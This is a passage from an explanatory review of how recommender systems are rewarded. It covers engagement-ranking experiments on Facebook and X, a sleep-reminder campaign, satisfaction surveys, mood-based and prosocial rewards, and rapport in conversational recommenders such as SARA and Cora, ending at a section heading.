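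None of this measurably changed affective polarisation, how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Two related experiments from the same election had similar results. One removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that this cut political news by more than half and left people knowing less about the news, but no less polarised. The other, described in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, reduced what people saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70% without measurably affecting their attitudes, even among those who had previously seen the most.

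These are large, well-designed trials, and they make it unlikely that a few months of Facebook's ranking in 2020 had a big effect on how partisan each user felt. They are weaker evidence about the algorithm's total effect. People outside the trials still had the usual feed, so politicians and publishers had the same incentive as before to write posts that the algorithm would promote. Meta also made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm during the trial, which Guess and colleagues did not report, so the feed used for comparison differed somewhat from the usual one. The participants were also existing users, and if the algorithm had already influenced their opinions or their choice of whom to follow, a few months without it might not undo this.

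### Turning the algorithm on at X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested that last possibility in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. The paper appeared online in *Nature* on 18 February 2026, but the experiment ran from July to September 2023, a few months after the Twitter audit. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to X's algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They didn't need X's cooperation, because users could already choose between the two feeds. About a quarter of the participants already used the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The study was completed by 4,965 people.

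Switching off the algorithmic feed had no significant effect on the political attitudes of people who had been using it, much as on Facebook. Switching it on for people who had been using the chronological feed increased their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who were switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither change affected party loyalty, affective polarisation or wellbeing.

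The likely explanation is the accounts people followed. The algorithmic feed contained 20% more conservative posts than the chronological one and 27% more posts from political activists, but 58% fewer from news organisations. People new to the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds included 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. People who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts they found through it, so they continue to see much of the same material.

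This is a good reason not to take the Meta trial as proof that ranking has no political effect, but it doesn't establish that Facebook's algorithm had one. The result for switching the algorithm on is based on about 1,200 people who had chosen a chronological feed, and they may respond to an algorithm differently from people who accept the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics but could not adjust for personality.

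The experiment also cannot show that maximising engagement caused the conservative shift. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, which is consistent with engagement ranking, but the researchers tested X's algorithm as a whole, including any preferences of X's owner built into it. An engagement-maximising feed with different users might favour different politics.

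Leaving a platform has had political effects that turning off its algorithm has not. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who gave up Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. In a similar study during the 2020 election, giving up Facebook appeared to reduce support for Trump, though the result did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance. Leaving removes both the ranking and the accounts a person follows. These findings therefore fit the explanation from X, but they would also fit a harm from social media unrelated to ranking.

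Most of the evidence from YouTube also weakens researchers' long-held suspicion that its recommendations lead ordinary viewers down "rabbit holes" to extreme videos. Milli and colleagues cite later studies in which viewers often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions or links from other sites, and Gauthier and colleagues cite research that found little evidence of filter bubbles on YouTube. But a recommendation may have led viewers to subscribe, so counting subscriptions as independent choices could understate the recommender's influence, as it would on X.

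### A sleep campaign that kept people up

Platforms sometimes try to reduce excessive use without changing what the recommender maximises, for example by adding reminders to take a break. In the two-selves model, such a reminder has no value in itself and doesn't tempt the impulsive self to keep watching. If reminders replaced one video in ten, the six-video session in the table above would shrink to about 4.8 items, and its value to the user would rise from 0 to 1.2.

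One of China's largest short-video platforms got the opposite result. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, June 2026) analyses a campaign that ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly videos of under thirty seconds that told viewers it was late and time to sleep. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the recommender raised the scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until each user had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

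Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign and total use by 2.18%. After the campaign ended, total use stayed about 1% higher for six more weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. These averages cover everyone in the campaign group, although only 18% of them received a reminder, compared with 2% of users outside it. For people who received a reminder because of the campaign, the paper estimates that late-night use rose by 93%. This is probably too high, because it compares the increase with the late-night use of an average user, and people who are on the app at 3 a.m. use it at night more than average.

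Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign gave the recommender new evidence about users' tastes. If it had rarely shown a user celebrity videos, it had little evidence of whether she liked them, so it continued to leave them out. When some users responded well to the campaign, their responses became training data, and the recommender changed what it showed them afterwards. YouTube's engineers deliberately sought similar evidence when they gave 5% of users more varied recommendations. The sleep campaign appears to have produced it by accident, by changing at most one of the roughly 400 videos that a typical user receives in a day.

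Several findings support this explanation. The mix of recommended videos changed and stayed different for eight weeks, and the categories that gained most tended to be those that fans of celebrity videos already watched. The share of recommendations going to games, for instance, rose by about 4%, while the share going to videos about books fell by more than 2%. Use of live streams, which the boosted feed did not control, stayed the same, so people had not simply become fonder of the app.

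People became more likely to watch recommended videos of almost every kind, with no clear link to celebrities. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the recommender had become better at choosing videos within each category. If the reminders had instead worked as advertisements for celebrity content, which is the main rival explanation, the increase should have shown up in celebrity-related videos in particular. Luo and colleagues can't rule out some advertising effect, though.

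Other details fit this explanation less well. The share of celebrity videos rose by only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, much less than the share of games. The researchers predicted the largest change among people who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Some of the shift towards games and anime might be a result of the extra late-night viewing rather than its cause, if people prefer such videos at night. The increase in use is well established, because the platform assigned users at random. The recommender's learning is a plausible cause, inferred from what the feed showed later. The true effect could be larger than the estimate, because both groups shared a recommender and some of what it learned from one may have affected what it showed the other.

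A recommender rewarded for engagement can use any response to a wellbeing message to learn what keeps people watching, even if it has no plan to manipulate them.

Luo and colleagues measured only use, so their results don't establish whether the campaign harmed users. They describe the change as a better match between people and videos. This is the revealed-preference interpretation, in which users stayed longer because they liked what they saw. On the two-selves interpretation, the recommender found videos that were harder to stop watching late at night. Both interpretations predict the same rise in use. Asking users how they had slept and whether they were glad to have stayed up would have helped to distinguish between the two.

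## Measuring satisfaction, wellbeing and social effects as rewards

Few people answer questions about whether they were glad to have watched something. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 2% responded when a large recommendation platform asked, and that the platform recorded thousands of clicks and views for every answer. Training needs a reward for every recommendation, so the researchers, most of them at Google, trained a network to predict the missing answers and included its predictions in the reward.

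### From a survey answer to a reward

The study started with the REINFORCE recommender that Chen and colleagues had developed, which was rewarded only for engagement. The platform asked randomly chosen users to rate, from one to five, how satisfying they found something they had recently watched or read. Earlier user studies had shown that a four or five meant the user was satisfied. In more than two million answers, people who gave high ratings had usually finished more of the item, but people who finished the same share of an item often rated it very differently, so the survey added information that completion alone did not provide.

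The new network estimates the probability, $p$, that a user would be satisfied with an item. Its inputs are the recommender's existing summaries of the user and the item, and the time the user spent on the item. Most survey answers were favourable, so a network could score well by predicting that everyone is satisfied. The researchers therefore counted each unfavourable answer several times in training, then adjusted the predictions to match the real mix of answers.

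The prediction then scales the engagement reward, $r^{\text{eng}}$:

$$r = \begin{cases} p \, r^{\text{eng}} & \text{if } p > 0.75 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the engagement reward is minutes watched. A user watches one video for 10 minutes with $p = 0.9$ and another for 12 minutes with $p = 0.7$. The first video's reward is 9, and the second's is 0 because it falls below the threshold. Without the threshold, the rewards would be 9 and 8.4, so training would favour the first video only slightly. In live tests, multiplying by $p$ without a threshold reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase satisfying engagement.

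Kuaishou also trains on survey answers. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) put the one-tap question "Are you satisfied with this video?" under some videos. A small separate part of the ranking network learns from the answers, so that the far more numerous clicks don't outweigh them. Direct preference optimisation, the technique used in the first OneRec, then transfers what this part has learned to the main ranker.

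| Change in live test | Google | Kuaishou (two settings) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied answers | +0.48% (five stars) | +0.93% / +0.53% |
| Dissatisfied answers | −1.89% (one or two stars) | −0.65% / −1.13% |
| Likes | +0.53% | +0.50% / +0.24% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% | Not reported |
| Time in app | Not reported | +0.40% / +0.34% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of Google's survey answers had been one or two stars, the share would have fallen to about 9.8%. The effects are small but consistent. At Google, likes rose and dislikes fell, although the satisfaction network had never been given either. At Kuaishou, satisfaction and time in the app rose together. However, the Kuaishou test lasted only seven days, and Google's just over a month.

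### Where predicted answers go wrong

Christakopoulou and colleagues suspect that people are more likely to answer a survey about something they enjoyed. Suppose satisfied users answer three times as often as dissatisfied ones. A video that satisfies half its viewers will then get 75% favourable answers, and a network that predicts answers perfectly will score it exactly at the threshold for a reward. Matching the predictions to the real mix of answers doesn't help, because non-response has distorted that mix. The ranking of videos stays correct if the distortion is the same for every video, but not if fans of one genre are more likely to answer than fans of another.

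Kuaishou shows its satisfaction question on about 0.5% of views and fewer than 2% of people tap it, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. The question appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so people who swipe away at once rarely get to answer. Li, He and colleagues compared the answers with behaviour and found that satisfied viewers also engaged more than usual, which suggests that people weren't tapping at random. But a survey is most useful where its answers disagree with behaviour, and agreement on average doesn't show that those answers are right.

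Both companies ask about something recent. A viewer might give a cliffhanger five stars at night and regret watching it the next morning. Asking her the next morning would capture the regret but make it harder to tell which video caused it. In *Surveys Without Questions*, Sinha, Jain and colleagues (2020) criticise conventional surveys for a similar problem: one rating has to cover a customer's whole experience, so it's hard to tell which part the customer liked or disliked. Their method, developed at Adobe, uses reinforcement learning to derive ratings from customers' clicks instead of a survey. The derived ratings predicted purchases better than survey answers did. That is useful to a shop, but a purchase is also a behaviour and doesn't show that the customer was satisfied.

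A policy that trains on these predictions can exploit their errors, as OneRec did with its reward model. Google also found that the user's history and circumstances alone predicted satisfaction as well as all the information about the item did. Some people may be easier to please, but knowing this doesn't help to choose between two videos for the same person. Combined with the threshold, it could also do harm, because if the network predicts that a user will be hard to please, few of her views will earn any reward and the policy will learn less about what she likes.

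Survey answers were also too rare to be the main measure in the live test, so the researchers used a second network to predict them. By this measure, satisfying engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. The second network had a different design and different inputs, so it could catch some of the first network's mistakes, but not those caused by differences between people who answer surveys and people who don't. The researchers suggest that predicting "satisfied or not" worked better than predicting the star rating because the second network had been trained in a similar way. The actual survey answers in the table are better evidence than these predictions.

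### Requests, regrets and return visits

Users can also tell a recommender what they want. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) lets them do this in ordinary language, so they could ask for something no click would reveal, such as fewer videos about dieting. But explicit controls probably share the survey's main weakness, since Christakopoulou and colleagues note that most people don't use even the like and dismiss buttons.

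Another option is to reward recommendations that people don't regret. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, define regret as the gap between the best option available to a person and the one she was recommended:

$$R_{ik} = \max_j U_{ij} - U_{ik}$$

Here $U_{ik}$ is what person $i$ gets out of activity $k$ after subtracting the cost of travelling to it. Suppose a restaurant across town is worth 8 to someone and the trip costs her 5 in time and petrol, while a nearby café is worth 5 and the trip costs 1. Her $U_{ik}$ is 3 for the restaurant and 4 for the café, so her regret from choosing the restaurant is 1. A recommender with a tolerance of 0.5 would not suggest the restaurant, and if no activity passed the test it would suggest nothing, which few engagement-driven systems are rewarded for doing.

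Uğurel and Yabe tested the rule on simulated travellers because nobody observes what a real person would have done otherwise. Their formula is also stricter than their description of it. They describe a comparison with what a traveller would have chosen on her own, but the formula uses the best of all the options, including ones she would never have found. A platform could ask people directly whether they wish they had spent the evening differently, but it would then face all the problems of surveys.

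Return visits are plentiful by comparison, and Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to extract from them what users value. The name comes from the psychological distinction between fast, impulsive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2), which also underlies the two-selves model. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, assume that each session makes the user more likely to return for two reasons. The pull of moreish videos is strong but fades quickly, while the pull of useful ones lasts. Her rate of return at time $t$ is

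$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t} \left[ m_{t'} \beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t - t')} + u_{t'} \beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t - t')} \right], \qquad \beta_1 > \beta_2$$

where $\mu$ is her basic rate, the sum covers her past sessions, and $m_{t'}$ and $u_{t'}$ measure how moreish and how useful the session at time $t'$ was. In the simulations $\beta_1$ is 4 and $\beta_2$ is 1. Suppose time is in days and a session scores 0.4 on both counts. Right afterwards, its moreishness adds 1.6 to her rate of return and its usefulness adds 0.4. A day later the figures are about 0.03 and 0.15. A system that sees which sessions were followed by a quick return and which by a later one can therefore work out what she finds useful, and rank by that alone.

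Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the effects of moreishness and usefulness if the model is right. On simulated users, ranking by estimated usefulness achieved the highest possible utility. Ranking by engagement achieved about half as much, even when moreishness and usefulness were only slightly opposed.

The method needs a lot of data. One experiment used 1,024 sequences of 1,000 sessions each for a single simulated user, and a person who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. Pooling similar users, as the paper suggests, would help. The proof assumes that what the app shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before, but a real recommender reacts to every visit.

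The assumption that impulses fade quickly is harder to defend. When the two effects faded at the same speed in the simulations, the method could no longer distinguish them. Allcott and colleagues' experiment with payments showed that phone habits can last for weeks, and this method would count such a habit as evidence of usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they leave long-term addictive behaviour out of the model, but argue that return visits should still, on average, be a better guide than clicks. That is plausible, but they have not tested it on real people.

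### Mood inferred from use

ESMR, the recommender described in *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation*, aims to reward improvements in mood. On ordinary days it shows whatever a conventional model expects the user to watch. After three days in a row of negative or neutral mood, a policy trained by reinforcement learning takes over, with the reward

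$$R = R_{\text{eng}} + \alpha R_{\text{emo}} + \beta R_{\text{cause}}$$

The first term rewards watching and scrolling. The second adds a bonus of 1 when the user's mood changes from negative to neutral or positive. The third rewards changes in the features of the user's behaviour that a statistical method has identified as causes of their mood the next day.

No real person's mood enters the system. The developers simulated 1,000 users for 30 days, sorted their days into five patterns of use, and gave each pattern an emotional label:

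| Pattern of use | Label |
|---|---|
| High interaction, steady viewing | Happy |
| Burst of likes and shares | Excited |
| Passive, low engagement | Disappointed |
| Much scrolling, little watching | Stressed |
| No activity | Churned |

A network then learned to predict a user's emotional state with 98.3% accuracy. The developers had derived the emotion labels from the usage data, so this figure measures how well the network recovered their sorting rule, not how well it detected feelings. The rule would label a user disappointed or churned if she put her phone down and spent a pleasant day with friends, and happy if she watched steadily until four in the morning.

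The "emotional" terms in the reward therefore largely reward engagement a second time. The three strongest supposed causes of next-day happiness were more watching, more scrolling and rising engagement, so the third term can reward the policy for increasing all of them. More watching was also one of the supposed causes of next-day stress.

The developers report that ESMR cut the average number of negative days from 5.2 to 2.1 while losing only 2.25% of the engagement reward. But when they tested the reward terms separately, the full system had 15.0 negative days, against 15.5 without the emotion term, and recovery took 7.8 days with the term and 7.7 without it. The paper doesn't reconcile the two counts of negative days for the full system. In the second test, the emotion term made almost no difference even to simulated moods.

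Better data would fix only some of these problems. The mood bonus rewards recovery from low mood, so the policy gets no bonus from a user who is content all month but gets one each time a user swings from misery to relief. ESMR's simulated users had fewer mood swings than before, so the policy apparently didn't exploit this loophole, but a stronger policy might. Mood is also only part of wellbeing. A film about bereavement might leave someone sad for an evening but glad to have seen it. Before using inferred mood as a wellbeing reward, developers would have to show that it matches what real people say about their own lives.

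### Rewarding effects on other people

Facebook made the best-known attempt to rank for social value in January 2018, when it changed its News Feed to favour "meaningful social interactions". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted people to see more from friends and family and expected them to spend less time on the site. But the system had to measure how meaningful interactions were by counting actions. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021, a like was worth one point, a reshare without added text five, and a substantial comment 30.

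Quarrels also produce long comments. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had started posting more negative material because it now spread further, and one Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%. Facebook later reduced the weight of predicted reshares for posts about politics and health. It denied that a ranking change was the source of society's divisions, which is fair, but the parties had made the narrower complaint that a reward had changed what people wrote.

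More recent experiments use language models to judge the content of posts instead of counting reactions. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension sent the posts in each feed to a language model, which identified those expressing hostility towards the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. The extension then moved these posts up for some participants and down for others. According to Northeastern University, people who saw fewer of them ended up about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more ended up about 2 points cooler. Because the effect appeared in both directions, the hostile posts very likely caused it. The 2020 trial that turned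 off Facebook's ranking found no such effect, but it changed many things about the feed at once.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether such effects last. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three entries and added two of their own. A browser extension then applied these algorithms to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the same election. They randomly assigned the 9,386 participants to one of the five algorithms or to the usual ranking.

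Across all five algorithms, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, enough to undo about two and a half years of its long-run growth in the United States. Only two algorithms had a statistically significant effect on their own. One added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum (−0.044 standard deviations). The other promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and demoted insults and moral outrage (−0.042). Participants' trust in other people rose slightly, but the experiment found no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

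The main result is barely statistically significant, and the researchers examined ten main outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, though those who dropped out did not differ measurably from those who stayed. In the result's favour, all five algorithms moved polarisation in the same direction, and the change was close in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found.

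In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, engagement fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. In their summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the organisers emphasise that a platform can make its feed calmer without losing users' attention. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford replies that engagement dropped on two of the three platforms. He speculates that X had become so infuriating that participants found the new feed a respite. The organisers say they can't explain the pattern.

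A Bluesky experiment around the same election also suggests that platforms have some freedom to rank posts differently. Researchers at Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research assigned 2,000 Republicans and Democrats to one of three feeds. The engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content. According to Northwestern University (2026), a feed that diversified how extreme its posts were reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

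Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such an algorithm for everyone. Their extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and politicians had no reason to write differently for a few thousand participants. Facebook's experience in 2018 suggests that politicians would respond to a change for everyone, although in that case the response was harmful.

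A language model can score a post immediately, so a societal objective of this kind would be much easier to add to a reward than a survey answer would. However, none of these experiments trained a policy on the scores. Doing so would reward the policy for recommending posts that the model rates as constructive, whether or not anyone felt warmer towards their opponents.

### Who decides what is good for a user

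A platform that rewards something other than engagement has to choose what to reward. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that, in practice, teams of employees choose a recommender's objectives and judge whether it has met them. Critics call this paternalism and would rather base the objectives on what users say they want.

They argue partly that the employees don't know enough. Google's survey found that people who behave identically can feel quite differently about what they watched, and ESMR's labels show how badly designers can guess. They also question the employees' authority, because a system that rewards better moods or milder politics treats a user's feelings as something for a company to manage. ESMR's developers warn of "unintended emotional manipulation" and call for consent and user controls. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, participants became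 cooler towards their own party as well as warmer towards the other. They had agreed to take part in an experiment, which users of an ordinary app wouldn't have done. Deferring to users also doesn't mean giving in to their impulses, since most of the people whom Allcott and colleagues offered time limits chose to restrict themselves.

Stated preferences always depend partly on the platform's choices. The same person may give opposite answers to "Are you satisfied with this video?" and "Are you glad you spent the evening this way?", and the platform decides which to ask. About 98% of people ignore the question, so somebody has to choose a default for them. These are good reasons to be careful about how and when to ask, but not to stop asking, because a company that ignores the answers has even less evidence of what its users want.

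The stronger objection is that a feed affects people other than the person reading it. Ranking by stated preference can filter out posts from political opponents, as it did in Milli and colleagues' re-sorted feeds. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the algorithms reduced polarisation, but participants rated their experience slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. The algorithm that added news reduced polarisation the most but also lowered these ratings the most, by 0.068 standard deviations, so a platform that relied only on its users' ratings would have dropped it.

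This objection justifies limits on what a user's preferences can decide, but it doesn't give a company the right to decide the rest. A user's considered judgement is the best available authority on whether her own evening was well spent. Whether a feed should make her less hostile to her neighbours is partly the neighbours' business, and it is a political question that a ranking team has no special standing to answer. Stray and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it, but researchers still decided what counted as constructive.

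Several members of the team are now building GreenEarth, which will let users of Bluesky and related apps choose or design such feeds. This doesn't impose a feed on anyone. But the people who choose a less hostile feed may be those who need it least, and politicians will have little reason to change what they post unless a great many others choose it too.

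## Rapport as a reward in conversational recommenders

A conversational recommender gets some evidence of user satisfaction without a survey, because people tell it what they want, complain when it gets something wrong, and become chatty or curt. Some researchers have tried to use this evidence as a reward, so that the system learns to build rapport with its users as well as recommend suitable items.

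The goal is rapport, which questionnaires usually break down into attention, friendliness and coordination. Someone who feels rapport will agree, for example, that the other speaker took an interest in them, was warm and seemed in sync with them. Earlier studies linked rapport with better learning and negotiation results, according to *Rapport in Agents*, a page on the website of Justine Cassell, a researcher who has worked on several of the systems below.

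### Conversational moves and the SARA trial

*Field Trial Analysis of Socially Aware Robot Assistant* (Pecune, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that recognises six conversational moves. A speaker can disclose something personal, invite the other person to do so, give praise, mention a shared experience, show attention with sounds such as "uh-huh", or break a social norm, for example by teasing. In a tutoring session from slides by Cassell, the pupil first admits that a problem is hard, which is a self-disclosure, and later tells the tutor "I don't need your help", which breaks a norm. That remark could be rude from a stranger and funny from a friend, so a system can't simply learn that some moves are good and others bad.

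The system, SARA, was an animated character that recommended sessions and people to meet at a large conference. It used a camera and a microphone to detect each attendee's moves, smiles, gaze and tone of voice. It used these to estimate the current level of rapport and choose its next move. The researchers had trained the estimator on 30-second clips of teenagers tutoring each other, which annotators had rated for rapport. A human operator approved SARA's decisions about the task, because the attendees included politicians and chief executives and the researchers didn't want to risk serious mistakes.

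The trial covered 69 conversations of about five minutes each and 203 recommendations. Attendees accepted reminders for 49% of the sessions SARA recommended, but introductions to only 23% of the people. An introduction involves another person and might be embarrassing, so whether people accept a recommendation depends on more than how suitable it is.

Annotators then rated the rapport in each conversation from 1 to 7, again using 30-second clips shown in random order. The researchers had expected good recommendations to increase rapport and bad ones to reduce it, but found no significant link. Attendees who had better rapport with SARA didn't accept more of its recommendations either.

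The trial was unlikely to detect such effects. Only 8% of the recommendations were clearly bad, average rapport stayed close to the middle of the scale, and five minutes may be too short for public figures to stop being polite. Everyone also met the same sociable SARA, so the trial couldn't compare it with an assistant that kept to the task.

Rapport tended to be lower when SARA took longer to respond (a correlation of −0.34) and when it talked much more than the attendee (−0.5). The second result might mean that people dislike long speeches from a machine, or just that people who are already bored say little.

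SARA's social and task decisions were largely separate. Its estimate of rapport affected how it phrased a recommendation, but not what it did next. Pecune and colleagues suggested using reinforcement learning to combine the two kinds of decision, with a reward for each.

### Training one policy for the task and the relationship

Pecune et al. took up this idea in their 2020 framework, which takes into account whether a user wants to build rapport at all. Earlier systems had looked for a single best policy for all users.

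The researchers started with a rule-based agent and a simulated user that communicated in dialogue acts. A dialogue act describes what an utterance does but not its wording. In a film recommender, for example, the agent's act might be "ask for favourite genre, and disclose own preference", and the user might reply with "give genre: comedy". Using acts limits the number of possible moves, so a program can generate many conversations with little computation.

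Each simulated user had a conversational goal. Research had sorted recommender users into people who actively wanted rapport and people who wanted a recommendation as efficiently as possible. Simulating users with different goals lets developers find out whether a policy that suits the first group annoys the second. Alankar Jain and Florian Pecune had designed an earlier simulator for socially aware agents with Yoichi Matsuyama and Justine Cassell in 2018.

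Nobody can judge rapport from a list of dialogue acts, so Pecune et al. paid crowd workers to write sentences for the agent and the simulated users. This turned the exchanges into readable conversations, and each conversation then received a single rapport score. Rapport depended on whether the two sides wanted the same kind of conversation:

| | User tries to build rapport | User sticks to the task |
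|---|---|---|
| **Agent tries to build rapport** | Higher rapport | Lower rapport |
| **Agent sticks to the task** | Lower rapport | Higher rapport |

A likely reason is that people notice when the agent's conversational style doesn't match their own. Someone in a hurry may find questions about her day intrusive, and someone who has just described her day may find it cold if the agent replies by asking for a genre. Two speakers who both stick to the task can work together smoothly without small talk.

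Pecune et al. used this result to design the social reward. A reward that only counted friendly remarks would have taught the agent to chat with everyone. Suppose, as a simplification, that the agent earns 1 when its style matches the user's goal and 0 when it doesn't, and that 60% of users want rapport. An agent that always chats earns 0.6 on average, and one that never chats earns 0.4. An agent that adapts to each user earns more than either if it identifies their goals correctly more than 60% of the time. However, it may have to try some small talk to find out what someone wants, which takes a little of a hurried user's time.

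The training combined supervised learning with reinforcement learning. As with OneRec, this combination is usually meant to give the policy a sensible starting point through imitation and then improve on it. It also helps keep the policy close to the kinds of conversation that have ratings.

Pecune et al. found that the trained agent performed better when it took users' conversational goals into account than when it didn't. This supports adapting to the user, but it doesn't show that rapport leads to better recommendations, because the two versions differed only in whether they adapted.

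More basically, the rapport scores measure only how a conversation reads to an observer. The conversations were between two programs, with lines written by crowd workers, so nobody in them felt any rapport. With only one score per conversation, it is also unclear which remark helped.

Participants' own ratings also have problems. Papangelis, in *Understanding how people rate their conversations*, points out that averaging them treats all users as alike, although people differ in what they need and expect. Users in that study who chose to hear a story from the agent tended to rate the conversation higher. The story may have pleased them, or sociable people may be more likely both to accept stories and to give generous ratings. If the second explanation is right, a policy based on the first will tell too many stories.

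### Small talk with real people

Several experiments have tested social conversation with human users. Yu, Black and Rudnicky (2017), in *Learning Conversational Systems that Interleave Task and Non-Task Content*, built a system that promoted films and could switch to everyday conversation when its attempts to talk about them failed. They used reinforcement learning to make the changes of subject coherent. People found the mixed system more engaging than one that only did the task, and it succeeded at the task more often. Because the task was to promote films, this success isn't evidence that the users benefited.

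Papaioannou, Dondrup and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid chat and task dialogue for more engaging hri using reinforcement learning*, also used reinforcement learning to combine chat with task dialogue, in this case on a robot. Users found the mixture more pleasant, with no significant loss in task completion. Ultes and Maier (2021), at Mercedes-Benz, found that training a dialogue policy on both user satisfaction and task success increased satisfaction without reducing success.

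The clearest test in a recommender used Cora, a chatbot that suggests recipes. Pecune, Callebert and Marsella (2020), in *A Socially-Aware Conversational Recommender System for Personalized Recipe Recommendations*, randomly assigned 106 people to a sociable version or one that kept to the task. The sociable Cora asked how they were and what they usually ate, agreed with them ("I'm hungry too!"), and described its own habits ("I try to eat healthy dinners myself"). Hand-written rules controlled both versions, so the experiment tests the effect of this sociable behaviour, not of a policy that learned when to use it. Participants could talk to Cora by typing or choosing from menus.

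They then rated a series of statements from 0 to 6:

| Statement | Task-only Cora | Sociable Cora |
|---|---|---|
| Cora and I established rapport | 3.53 | 4.68 |
| I would use Cora in the future | 4.25 | 4.98 |
| Cora gave sufficient details about the recipes | 4.09 | 4.72 |
| The recipes matched my preferences | 4.58 | 4.70 |
| I intend to make the recipe | 4.11 | 4.45 |

The differences in the first three rows are statistically significant. Small talk therefore made people feel more rapport and made them more willing to come back, but they didn't think the recipes suited them much better.

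Five questions measured intention to cook, and together they showed no significant effect, although the average was about 0.44 points higher for the sociable version. With 53 people in each group, an experiment would fail to detect a real difference of that size about six times in ten, so it remains unclear whether rapport makes people more likely to follow a recommendation. The participants were crowd workers paid 75 cents for about six minutes, and nobody checked whether they cooked anything.

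Earlier systems had mixed results too. Pecune and colleagues describe Rea, a virtual estate agent that used small talk. Extroverts trusted Rea more when it made small talk, but there was no evidence that the small talk persuaded people to pay more for a flat. Tinker, a virtual museum guide, held visitors' attention better when it used social conversation, and they remembered more about the exhibits as a result. This clearly benefited the visitors, because they had come to learn about the exhibits.

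One of Cora's users complained of too much unimportant conversation and asked for two modes, "talkative and time-efficient". These modes match the two groups that the simulated users represent, and the request is a good argument for letting people choose the style. A setting would be more reliable than a policy that infers the user's preference, although few people may bother to change it.

### Higher ratings without better recommendations

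Participants thought the sociable Cora gave more details about the recipes, but its extra remarks were mostly opinions such as "It's personally one of my favorites!" Pecune, Murali and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect in an earlier experiment with films, reported in *A Model of Social Explanations for a Conversational Movie Recommendation System*. To design the system's explanations, they analysed 32 recorded phone conversations about films. Personal opinions made up 39% of the explanations in those conversations and personal experiences 17%, while only 7% reported someone else's opinion.

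The researchers built an agent that explained its recommendations in the same way. In one conversation it suggested the film *Goats* and added, "I really enjoyed that one." Such explanations improved people's opinion of the system and the conversation, regardless of how good the recommendations were.

This makes user ratings a risky reward for a system that can be charming. Suppose people give 5 to a good film and 3 to a poor one when the recommendation is plain, and friendly remarks add 1 to either rating. A friendly recommender that picks a good film 60% of the time then averages 5.2, while a plain one that always picks a good film averages 5. Training on these ratings would favour the friendly recommender even though it makes worse choices. A friendly and accurate policy would score higher still, but finding out what someone will enjoy is much harder than sounding enthusiastic, so the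 policy may learn to sound enthusiastic first.

Rapport may also make people more forgiving of mistakes. One participant wrote that Cora "kind of ignored my dietary preferences" but sounded natural compared with most chatbots. Typing led to more misunderstandings than the menus did, and the gap in ratings between the two was smaller with the sociable Cora, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. If the effect is real, it helps when the mistake is trivial and the user would otherwise give up, but it could harm someone with an allergy.

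One remedy is to ask users about the conversation when it ends and about the recipe after they have eaten the dish. The second question would have the usual drawbacks of a delayed survey, but the answers would be less likely to reward the system for its manner.

### Rewards from simulated emotion

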